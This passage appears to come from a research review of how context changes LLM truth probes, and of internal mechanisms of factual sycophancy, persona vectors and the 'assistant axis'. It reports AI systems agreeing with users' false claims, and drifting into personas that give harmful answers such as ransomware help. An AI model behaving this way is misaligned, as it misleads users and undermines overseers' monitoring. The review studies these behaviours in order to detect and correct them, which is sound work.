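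The reversal appeared in the earliest layers where the probe could read factuality, about a third of the way through the model, and persisted in later layers, so it is unlikely to be an adjustment made only near the output. Contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels, did no better. Of 100 directions it found, Lampinen and colleagues kept the 70 that classified generic facts well with no conversation in the context. After a conversation, many of these did worse than chance even on generic facts.

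A probe trained without the opposite-day examples gave similar results, so obedience to an explicit instruction to invert answers doesn't explain the reversal. But the control doesn't rule out that a probe could learn to discount knowingly false answers and still respond to whatever the current speaker sincerely believes. The speaker on opposite day knows the right answer and says the opposite, whereas the assistant in the chakra script means what it says.

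### Live conversations, arguments and stories

Gemma had not written either of those conversations, so Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as they could. They found a similar reversal.

That similarity is not very surprising, because a model's activations depend only on its weights and the text, so a replay of Gemma's own words would give exactly the same activations as the live conversation did. The live version tests only whether the kind of text Gemma writes has the same effect as another model's. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) used a version of the 20 questions game and found that a model's secret choice drifted from turn to turn unless the context stated it, which suggests that models carry little from one turn to the next that isn't in the text.

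In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, Gemma's readings swung back and forth depending on which side it was playing. A further test added a final exchange to the chakra conversation. The user reveals that this was an evaluation, and the assistant criticises its earlier answers. The margin for chakra questions rose considerably but stayed below zero. The margin for generic questions shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly, so a smaller margin doesn't always mean worse answers.

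Explicit fiction changed the readings far less than the conversations did. When the user asked for a science-fiction story and the assistant wrote one about a civilisation inside the Sun, the readings hardly changed. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model with Gemma's name that becomes conscious.

The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-weight Gemma, and the 4-billion-weight model showed little change, possibly because it is worse at using a long context. Evidence from other model families is thin. Qwen 3 14B answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly before any conversation, which is about chance, so there was nothing to reverse. However, *Not One Belief* reports that on Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe frozen at the first turn later moved with the answer that the model kept.

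Steering also became unreliable. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction at the token just before the answer. Steering along it pushed Gemma towards "Yes" on every question when there was no conversation in the context, but towards "No" after the chakra conversation. Steering still worked as intended after the consciousness conversation, so a method that works in one long conversation may fail in another. This experiment doesn't show that the truth readings cause the answers, because those readings come from a later token.

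### Momentary belief or role

Gemma's beliefs may have changed for the length of the conversation, or its representations may track the role it is playing, in which case the probe measures what the current character believes. Lampinen and colleagues prefer the role-play account because the probe's readings alternated during the argument, live and replayed conversations had similar effects, and stories had a weak effect.

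The argument provides the strongest evidence here. In its later turns, the context contains both sides' points, so if the model weighted them all, what it represents as true should settle instead of changing with each speaker. But it would also change if the model gave most weight to the latest message, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of message order.

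The other two results fit either account. Replays should work whether the model is updating its beliefs or adopting a role. A story isn't evidence that anyone lives inside the Sun, so a model that updated its beliefs sensibly would also ignore it.

Three further tests could help to separate the accounts:

- Researchers could put the same claims about chakras in a document or in the user's messages, so that the assistant never endorses them. If the readings still reversed, the model would not need to be playing a believer.
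- They could ask a question where the false claim might do harm, such as whether to replace a prescribed medicine with chakra healing, as Slocum and colleagues did with a model told to pretend.
- They could train a probe on characters who sincerely hold false beliefs, with each answer labelled by the real truth, much as von Klinski and colleagues did. If that probe still picked out the right answers about chakras, the model would be representing the truth alongside the character's view.

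The model may also still separate true from false, but along a direction that no longer matches the probe's. *How Context Shapes Truth* found that context which contradicts what a model learned in training rotates its truth vectors more than context which agrees with it. Rotation alone probably doesn't explain Lampinen and colleagues' result. If the probe starts out roughly aligned with the truth vector, a 90-degree turn would only bring the margin to zero, and a clearly negative margin would take a larger turn. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, the average angles started near 90 degrees in the early layers and fell in the middle layers, where truth was easier to read.

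### Reading, debate and persuasion

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for similar changes in the behaviour of larger commercial models. They asked a model for its position, gave it a task that filled its context, and then asked again. They also measured its actions by giving it tasks in which it had to choose a tool, where each choice implied a position.

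After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its action in 40.6%. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 24.9% and 40.0%, so a model's actions can change more often than its stated positions. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases when a second model tried to persuade it by supplying information. Stated positions changed little with further rounds of persuasion, but actions kept changing.

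Each model in the debates had an assigned side to defend, and some of the change may be that role carrying over into its final answer. Reading avoids this problem because nobody asks the model to argue for anything. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated political positions after reading long political texts, mostly toward the views in the text. Changes were smaller when models did their own web research, perhaps because the research tool kept only short excerpts and summaries.

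Geng and colleagues also tested whether particular passages were responsible for the shifts by blanking out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question. The shifts persisted and did not consistently grow or shrink. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than its specific information. That would fit the role-play account, since a whole book in a conservative voice could suggest a conservative speaker. But some of the texts ran to tens of thousands of words, so blanking out 200 sentences may leave most of the argument in place.

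Their study covers only what models say and do, mostly on questions of value, and leaves internal representations to future work.

### Context as evidence about the speaker

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a mathematical account of why such shifts can be sudden. They treat the context as evidence about which persona is in play. Each example that fits a persona raises its odds, and steering the activations acts like a change to the odds the model started with:

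$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $c$ is the persona, $x$ is the context, $N$ is the number of examples in it, and $m$ is the steering strength. The term $b$ is the starting log-odds, which is negative for a persona that the model would rarely adopt unprompted. The constant $a$ sets how much steering counts, $\gamma$ sets how much the examples count, and $\alpha$ makes each new example count for less than the one before.

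Take invented values of $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, with no steering. The persona has a probability of about 2% with no examples, 12% with 4, 50% with 16 and 88% with 36. The number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not is

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds would lower this from 16 to 9.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They showed the model up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, answering whether it would say a given statement. The fitted formula predicted the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fitting with an average correlation of 0.98, and it predicted the crossover points with a correlation of 0.97.

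"Belief" in this work means the probability that a given persona is speaking. A high probability for the psychopath persona predicts a psychopath's answers, but doesn't show whether the model represents any fact differently. Applied to the chakra conversation, the formula would describe how quickly Gemma settles on a mystical persona, which is closer to role-play than to a change in what it represents as true about chakras. The examples were short answers in a fixed format, so it is a guess that the effect of an argument in ordinary prose builds up in the same way.

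The formula also assumes that steering shifts the odds the same way in every context, but Gemma's steering direction had the opposite effect after the chakra conversation. The two findings don't strictly conflict, since one direction was for a persona and the other for answering "Yes", but the effect of steering may not be constant in long conversations.

### Why results on prompting conflict

The evidence on prompting seems mixed. Lampinen and colleagues' conversations reversed the probe readings, and Slocum and colleagues' convincing prompts made most false facts look true to a probe, but Sturgeon and colleagues' historical characters barely changed the probe readings. The three studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

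| | Replayed conversation | Prompted fact | Prompted character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Content of the context | The assistant asserts the claims itself | A system prompt argues for the claim | A system prompt gives a name, period and manner of speaking |
| Claims tested | Chakras and the model's consciousness | Invented facts, from plausible to absurd | Outdated beliefs from the character's time |
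| Where the probe reads | "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's turn | End of a multiple-choice answer in the assistant's turn | End of a statement in the user's turn |
| Probe's training data | Yes/no answers in chat format, some on opposite day | Multiple-choice answers in chat format | Bare statements |
| Sign of change | Wrong answers outscore right ones | False answer classified as true and true answer as false | Claim rises on a scale set by true and false statements |

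Both studies used Llama 3.3 70B, so the choice of model can't explain why the prompted facts and the prompted characters gave different results. Nobody has replayed the chakra conversation to that model. If larger models shift more, as they did within the Gemma family, Llama should shift at least as much as Gemma did.

Only one explanation, the position at which activations are read, has been tested directly across two of these studies. When Sturgeon and colleagues rescored their statements using the method of Slocum and colleagues, their results changed little. That test doesn't cover the single-word answers in the study by Lampinen and colleagues. The word "Yes" has no content of its own, so its activations may depend more on how well the answer fits the conversation.

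There is only partial evidence on how the probes' training data affects their results. Adding opposite-day examples made little difference on Gemma. Chat formatting made a large difference for von Klinski and colleagues on Llama, though Sturgeon and colleagues' probe ranked chat-formatted statements well at the deeper of their two layers. No team has applied its probe to another team's prompts. The measures also differ and can disagree, because the score for the aether claim alone can stay low while the gap between that claim and its denial narrows.

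The plausibility of a claim matters at least for prompted facts, since prompting was less effective for the most absurd ones. Plausibility may also have helped the conversation about chakras reverse the readings. Gemma initially got 99.0% of general facts right but only 77.8% of the chakra questions, so its weaker knowledge of chakras may partly explain the reversal. A conversation in which the assistant insists that sound travels through a vacuum would test this.

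The most plausible explanation is that some contexts assert the claim being tested and others don't. Darwin's prompt never mentions the aether, while the chakra script and the convincing prompts state their claims outright. The generic questions offer some support, because the model, probe and token were the same and only the claims the conversation dealt with were reversed. But Gemma also knew those claims less well, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

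Asserting a claim can't be enough to change what a model represents as true, since stories barely moved the readings. Sutradhar and Roger's Jacobian lens readings are another counterexample, because an unmodified Qwen 3 8B still registered a prompted fact as false. Signs of falsehood appeared even while it processed another model's answers, which treated the fact as true. The prompt stated the fact without arguing for it, unlike Slocum and colleagues' persuasive prompts. Qwen 3 8B is also fairly small, and the lens is a different instrument from a truth probe. Any of these differences could explain the result.

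Compliance may explain some of the effect of the conversations, as it may explain the effect of the prompted facts. The opposite-day control rules out only the simplest form of compliance in the conversations, and the prompted facts had no such control.

An experiment on one model with one probe could settle much of this. It would apply the probe to the aether claim and its denial after Darwin's usual prompt, after a prompt containing arguments for the aether, and after a replayed conversation in which Darwin defends the aether. A fourth condition, in which the user gives the same defence and the model has no assigned character, would show how much of any shift comes from the argument and how much from the role.

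## Whether a model that agrees with a user has changed its answer inside

A user who insists on a wrong answer puts a false claim into the conversation, as the assistant's lines did in the chakra script. Models often go on to agree with it. For example, a model that correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia may agree with a user who believes it is Sydney. This is factual sycophancy, in which a model endorses a false claim it would reject if the user hadn't made it.

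### Three accounts of factual sycophancy

Researchers have proposed three accounts of what happens inside a model when it agrees with a user who is wrong. On the override account, the model represents the user's claim as false but agrees anyway. On the blocking account, the user's opinion stops the correct answer from forming. On the updating account, the model treats the user's claim as evidence and gives it too much weight.

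| Account | Expected inside the model | Expected result of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Override | A signal that the claim is false, even when the model agrees | Removing the signal makes the model agree more often |
| Blocking | The correct answer never becomes the leading candidate | Activations from a run without the opinion restore the correct answer |
| Updating | The same components respond to users and to other sources | The model gives in more often to sources that seem reliable |

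If the override account is right, sycophancy is a performance. The blocking account implies a real but temporary change in the answer the model computes. The updating account mainly explains why the user's claim has any influence, so it is compatible with either.

Much of the evidence concerns attention heads, the components in each layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Small models have a few hundred of them and large models several thousand.

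### Silencing the heads that register an error

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues for the override account, using twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey compared prompts in which a user gives a wrong answer to a trivia question with prompts in which the user gives the right one. Pandey also compared true and false statements with no user involved. Pandey calls this task "lying", but the word refers only to an internal difference between true and false assertions and implies no intent.

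For each head $h$ in layer $l$, Pandey measured how much its output differed between the two kinds of prompt:

$$w_{l,h} = \left\lVert W_O^{(l,h)}\left(\bar{v}_{l,h}^{+} - \bar{v}_{l,h}^{-}\right)\right\rVert_2$$

Here $\bar{v}^{+}$ and $\bar{v}^{-}$ are the head's average outputs for the two kinds of prompt, and $W_O$ converts them into what the head adds to the model's activations. A high value means the head's output depends strongly on whether the claim is right.

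The same heads tended to rank highest for sycophancy and lying. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, the top 15 for each task had 13 in common, compared with about one expected by chance. The median overlap across the twelve models was 67%. The overlap in Gemma stayed at 13 when Pandey replaced the lying task with another that involved judging correctness, but fell to 5 when the replacement didn't involve correctness.

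Pandey then set the outputs of Gemma's shared heads to zero. Gemma went from agreeing with users who were wrong 28% of the time to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts went from 69% to 70%. Qwen 2.5 32B's accuracy also barely changed when the outputs of its shared heads were set to zero.

This is good evidence that a model can lose its resistance to users while keeping its factual knowledge. Gemma judged the facts equally well with the heads silenced, so those heads can't be where it stores them. They seem to carry a signal that stops the model from agreeing. A rise in sycophancy is therefore not a sign that a model has lost the facts.

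The experiment is weaker evidence that models notice the error when they agree with the user. The rise from 28% to 81% comes from questions on which Gemma had originally resisted. To test the override account, we need to know whether the error signal was present in the 28% of cases where Gemma already agreed. Pandey's comparison groups prompts by whether the user was right, not by whether the model gave in, so the average difference could come mostly from prompts on which the model resisted.

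Silencing the heads didn't have the same effect in the 70-billion-weight models. Pandey attributes this to other heads doing the same job. Removing the sycophancy direction from the activations still raised Llama 3.3 70B's sycophancy by 27 percentage points.

In two further cases, training greatly reduced sycophancy but changed the measured internal structure very little. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same base weights but different post-training. Sycophancy fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 of the top 72. Pandey also trained Mistral 7B to resist users who were wrong, which cut its sycophancy from 28% to 2%. A probe trained on sycophancy transferred to lying about as well after this training as before.

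*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) found only limited overlap between a sycophancy direction and known truthfulness directions in two smaller models. This is consistent with the overlap in heads, since one head can write along different directions for different tasks. For example, Pandey found that when a model agreed with a contested opinion, where no answer is factually correct, it used many of the same heads, but they wrote along a direction almost perpendicular to the one for factual correctness.

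### Whether the correct answer forms

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) supports the blocking account. The researchers gave seven models, each with about 7 billion weights, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and added a sentence in which the user said they believed a wrong option. On average, the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. The average overstates how often the user's statement changed a correct answer to a wrong one, because it includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway. A model guessing at random among four options would agree with the user about a quarter of the time.

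To follow the options through the layers, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at each one. This gives each option a logit, the raw score that the model would turn into a probability if it stopped at that layer. They rescaled the four logits into a decision score:

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\text{low}}}{l_{\text{high}} - l_{\text{low}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $l_x$ is the logit of option $x$, and $l_{\text{low}}$ and $l_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest of the four logits. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. For example, if the logits for A, B, C and D are 1, 5, 2 and 3, then B scores 1, D scores 0.5, C scores 0.25 and A scores 0. Logits a hundred times smaller would give the same scores, so the decision score measures where an option stands relative to the others but not how strong the preference is.

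In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead in the first ten layers. Their scores separated between layers 16 and 19. The correct answer moved ahead when the user gave no opinion, but when the user gave one, the user's answer became dominant at about layer 19 and the correct answer never built a strong lead. The blocking account predicts this pattern. The pattern also counts against a simple version of the override account, in which the model first settles on the correct answer and then replaces it.

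The researchers tested this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. At layer 32 of Llama, patching in activations from a run without the user's opinion lowered sycophancy by 36%. The reverse swap raised sycophancy to 47% on questions where the user had given no opinion. But layer 32 is the model's last layer, so patching it is close to swapping the answers themselves and doesn't show where or how the user's opinion took effect.

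Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, go further and argue that the correct answer is erased. They added wrong hints to medical questions and attributed the hints to people with different levels of expertise. Using probes and the logit lens, they traced the loss of the correct answer to a late layer in three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The loss was greater when the hint was attributed to someone with more authority, and written reasoning only partly reversed it.

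"Erased" may be too strong, since an answer that can no longer be detected at one layer and token could still exist elsewhere. In a multiple-choice question, for instance, the correct option is still in the prompt. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) traces persuasion to a few attention heads that copy whichever option they attend to. Persuasion mainly changes which option they attend to, so the correct option would remain intact even though the heads no longer copy it.

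### How the user's opinion reaches the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, offer a more precise test on the same Llama model. They kept only questions that it answered correctly alone and wrongly once the user gave an opinion, so every case involved a correct answer that the model gave up. They then patched activations at the prompt's last token, one layer at a time, from the run without the opinion into the run with it:

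$$\bar{\Delta}(l) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the logit of the model's original answer minus the logit of the user's answer. A result of 0 means patching layer $l$ had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

Patching began to restore the correct answer at about layer 12. For comparison, the researchers patched between prompts that contained no opinion, in which they had swapped the letters of two options so that the correct answer had a new letter. This had almost no effect before layer 17. The model therefore seems to retrieve its answer from layer 17 onwards, and the user's opinion seems to enter about five layers earlier and bias the retrieval.

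A small group of early attention heads carries the user's opinion. Silencing a few of them removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described the answer without using any of its words, so these heads aren't just copying an answer letter.

Silencing these heads made a model less sycophantic, while silencing Pandey's heads had the opposite effect. Factual accuracy barely changed in either case. Models may therefore contain some heads that push towards the user's answer and others that push against it, although the two results come from different models.

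Chen and colleagues found a different mechanism when the user only expressed doubt, as in "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Several of the heads specific to doubt strongly encoded the model's original answer, and the researchers think these heads suppress that answer. Genadi and colleagues also found that influential heads attend closely to the user's words of doubt.

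The model still encodes the answer it suppresses, which looks more like override than blocking. But the model had just written that answer in the conversation, so its attention heads could encode it as its earlier answer without representing it as true.

### The user's claim as weak evidence

Researchers often explain sycophancy as approval-seeking that models learn because human raters prefer responses that affirm their views. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that this explanation puts too much emphasis on the user. Models also revise their answers when an expert, a textbook or a search tool supplies new information, and usually they should. On this view, sycophancy occurs when the same process gives too much weight to an unsupported claim.

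The experiment used two Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, on questions that the models answered correctly on their own. For each question, the prompts endorsed the same wrong option but attributed the endorsement to different sources. The models followed experts and reference works much more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt stated a higher accuracy for it (20%, 50% or 90%). When a credible source and the user endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's answer more often than the user's.

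The models still followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from an unnamed third party.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models agree with users to win their approval. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only a private grader would see it. Models seeking approval should agree less when the user can't see the answer, but the user's wrong claim had about the same effect in both cases. They also checked that the models understood who would see the answer and could use that information in another task where it affected the best choice.

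This is fairly strong evidence against deliberate flattery of a particular audience. Approval could still be the original cause, since training on human ratings could have produced a habit of agreement that no longer depends on the audience. Both prompts also included the statement that only factual correctness would affect the score, which may have weakened any attempt to please the user.

Shapira and colleagues then compared how often models adopt an answer from the user and from a source the prompt describes as trustworthy. Half the suggestions corrected an initial error, so adopting a suggestion was not always a mistake.

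| Model | Adopts the user's answer | Adopts a trustworthy source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most suggestions from trustworthy sources, including correct ones. The source made a difference of only 6 percentage points for Opus 5, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. A model can therefore score low on sycophancy because it rarely accepts suggestions, rather than because it judges evidence well.

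### Weights shared with useful updating

The Claude and GPT weights are not public, so Shapira and colleagues looked for shared mechanisms in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They scored each weight $w$ by estimating how much less likely the sycophantic responses would become without it:

$$S(w) = -\mathbb{E}\left[w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\right]$$

The loss $\ell$ is low when the model assigns a high probability to a sycophantic response. A high $S(w)$ means that setting the weight $w$ to zero should raise this loss. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero.

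On new questions, the rate at which Llama gave in to users fell from 57.4% to 37.5%. Its performance on general tasks stayed close to the original, and removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. But Llama also became less responsive to reliable sources, though none had appeared in the data used to choose the weights. The researchers measured how far each message moved the log-odds of an answer in the direction that the message encouraged:

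| Message to Llama 3.1 8B | Shift before removal | Shift after removal |
|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 |
| User doubts a right answer | 3.33 | 2.97 |
| Reliable source doubts a wrong answer | 1.84 | 1.57 |

The removal weakened the effect of a correct assertion from a reliable source by more than half, but it weakened the effect of messages that only expressed doubt much less. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that Llama handles doubt and stated opinions with largely different heads. In Qwen, by contrast, responses to doubt and to assertions fell by similar proportions.

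When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched those selected for sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. Sycophancy and useful updating therefore share some weights but are not the same mechanism.

Neither the behavioural tests nor the weight removal measured what the models represented as true. The shared weights might help a model revise its judgement, or they might only help it output an option that someone has endorsed. Either would produce the pattern in the table.

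### Facts, opinions and uncertainty

The disagreement may be partly because "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise, and could strengthen or weaken each behaviour without affecting the others. Shapira and colleagues also found that their weight removal didn't consistently reduce excessive praise for a user's work or validation of a user's moral views.

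In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) separated factual sycophancy from opinion sycophancy, in which a model drops a neutral position and endorses the user's opinion. They trained a probe on each kind to distinguish sycophantic responses from non-sycophantic ones, then tested each probe on the other kind.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUC, Gemma 3 12B | AUC, Llama 3.1 8B |
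|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Gemma seems to represent factual sycophancy and sycophancy about politics or morals in much the same way, while Llama mostly separates them. Steering showed a similar difference between the models. In Gemma, the direction for one kind of sycophancy changed the other almost as effectively as the other's own direction did, but in Llama it was much less effective. A probe for factual sycophancy could therefore miss agreement about politics or morals in one model and detect it in another. Because the researchers read the activations after the complete response, some of the probes' success may come from recognising the wording of a retraction.

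A model may also give in because it was unsure to begin with. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked six open models each question 100 times, and GPT-5.4 50 times, before putting any pressure on them. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the answers:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of samples that gave answer $a$. If every sample gives the same answer, $H$ is 0, and if the samples split evenly between two answers, $H$ is 1. The researchers then had the model choose an answer and suggested a new, wrong one.

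On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7.0% of the time when $H$ was 0 and 77.2% of the time when $H$ was above 0. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 5.5% and 21.9%. Across all seven models and four sets of questions, switching was usually more common under uncertainty. This supports the updating account, because the same claim should have more influence on a weakly held answer. But uncertainty of this kind can't explain every switch, because the models also switched on some questions where every sample had agreed, at average rates from 10.1% to 29.0% depending on the subject.

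### Commitment during reasoning

In most of these experiments, the model answers immediately. A reasoning model writes many sentences before answering, and its preferred answer can change partway through. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) studied four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. In each conversation, the user revealed some personal stake or uncertainty before suggesting a wrong answer to a science question.

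Duszenko looked for sentences in a model's reasoning that commit the model to the user's answer. For each sentence, the model completed its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. Duszenko called a sentence a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points.

In one example, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami asks what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first gives a higher probability to the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. Its fifth sentence mentions the village and leans towards the user's answer. The log-ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the user's answer falls from +5.4 to −2.4.

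Probes for sycophantic anchors were 55% to 68% accurate at the end of the prompt (chance is 50%) and 73% to 78% accurate at the anchor itself. Duszenko concludes that commitment builds up gradually and isn't determined by the prompt. The increase is clear, but the 68% suggests that some of the bias may already be present before the reasoning starts. The answer can also be partly predicted from the text of the reasoning. For one of the four models, a simple classifier based on word counts did better than the probe.

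In the tsunami example, the correct answer forms and then loses its lead. Neither the blocking account nor the idea that the model makes a fixed decision at the start would predict this. Once the model has written a justification for the user's answer, that text can influence everything it writes afterwards.

### How far the accounts conflict

The override and blocking accounts conflict less than they seem to, because their main tests measure different things. Pandey measured a reaction to a false claim, and Wang and colleagues measured how the options rank as candidates for the output. A model could represent "Sydney" as wrong even if "Canberra" never became the top candidate. The updating account could then explain why the user's claim had enough influence to determine the output.

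Joswin and colleagues claim that the error signal is erased when a model gives in, which is hard to reconcile with Pandey's claim that models register the error throughout. Both studied Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers could apply Pandey's measure to the questions that Chen and colleagues selected, on which the model is known to have given in. If the signal is as strong there as on questions where the model resists, that would favour the override account, while a much weaker signal would favour blocking.

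The studies also disagree about the effect of authority. Wang and colleagues found that a user's claimed expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model, and that Llama's activations for beginners and experts largely overlapped. Joswin and colleagues found a graded response to authority in the same Llama model, and Guo and colleagues found that perceived expertise increased switching in larger models. The type of question and the wording may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues had users describe themselves in general terms, while Joswin and colleagues attributed medical hints to people of different ranks.

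For stated opinions in models of about 8 billion weights, the blocking account currently has the best direct evidence, because Chen and colleagues examined only cases where the model gave up a correct answer. The best evidence for the updating account comes from the behaviour of much larger commercial models, whose activations these researchers couldn't examine. It is unclear whether those models also lose the correct answer internally or keep it and defer to the user.

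Ying and colleagues' truth probes scored near chance on sycophantic answers. Depending on which account is right, either the probes missed an error signal or the model contained none.

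## Internal directions for personas, traits and values

Researchers who study character start from behaviour, because there are no agreed answers about kindness or malice for a probe to learn from. They collect responses that show a trait and responses that don't, then compare the model's activations on the two sets to find a direction for the trait. They can use these directions to detect and change a model's character fairly well. It is harder to show that the directions represent what a model values, because kind and malicious responses also differ in tone, vocabulary and how far they obey the prompt.

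### Making and using a trait direction

The standard recipe comes from Anthropic's 2025 paper *Persona vectors*. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, apply it to 53 traits. They instruct a model to show a trait in one set of answers and to avoid it in another. For trait $t$ and layer $\ell$, the trait direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x \in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x \in D_t^-} h_\ell(x)$$

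Here $D_t^+$ and $D_t^-$ are the answers with and without the trait, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the average activation over the tokens of answer $x$.

In an invented example, each activation has only two numbers. If sycophantic answers average (4, 1) and the others average (1, 5), the direction is the difference, (3, −4), which has length 5. Researchers score a new answer by projecting its activations onto the direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding the results and dividing by the direction's length. An answer at (2, 1) scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4. The sycophantic average scores 1.6 and the other average −3.4, so this answer is nearer the sycophantic end. Steering the model by adding half of the direction to this answer's activations would raise the score from 0.4 to 2.9.

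*Persona vectors* used such directions for traits including evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Beckmann and Butlin report in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) that the vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. A model that moves along the evil vector during training tends to give more malicious answers afterwards, and subtracting the vector suppresses them.

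Any fine-tuning moves a model's activations, so a shift along a trait direction needs a comparison. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trained 24 versions of Qwen 3 8B, each on a different trait, and measured how far each had moved on neutral prompts. About half the length of the average shift lay along one axis that all the versions shared. Versions with opposite behaviour did not move in opposite directions, so an auditor can't assume that movement away from "honest" is movement towards "dishonest".

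Harmless training of the same kind is a good comparison. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on insecure or secure code using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training on insecure code moved the model 8.6 units along a misalignment-persona direction, while training on secure code moved it 0.2, so fine-tuning on code in general can't explain the difference.

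The recipe can also miss a direction that exists. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers, so Zeng and colleagues had none from which to compute an average. They instead took an evil vector from a fine-tuned variant and added it to the unmodified model. The vector worked, though the model sometimes still refused in its written reasoning.

### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed directions for whole characters instead of single traits. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to leviathan, and answer 1,200 prompts in each. They kept the answers that a judge model rated as in character and averaged the activations for each role.

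They then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main one ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant lay almost at the professional end. The assistant axis is the Assistant's average activation minus the average over the fully played roles:

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

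To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models being studied stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

The latest user message predicted much of a model's position on the axis ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77) but little of the change from its previous position ($R^2$ of 0.10). The last message therefore seems to set the model's position regardless of where it was before, and a request for a checklist could bring it back after a conversation about its inner life. This would fit a change in the model's manner of speaking much better than a settled change in its values.

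Position on the axis still predicts behaviour. In one experiment, the model was given a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second, such as how to run a ransomware attack. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second answer was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, and the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. The axis measures distance from the default character and doesn't distinguish good characters from bad ones.

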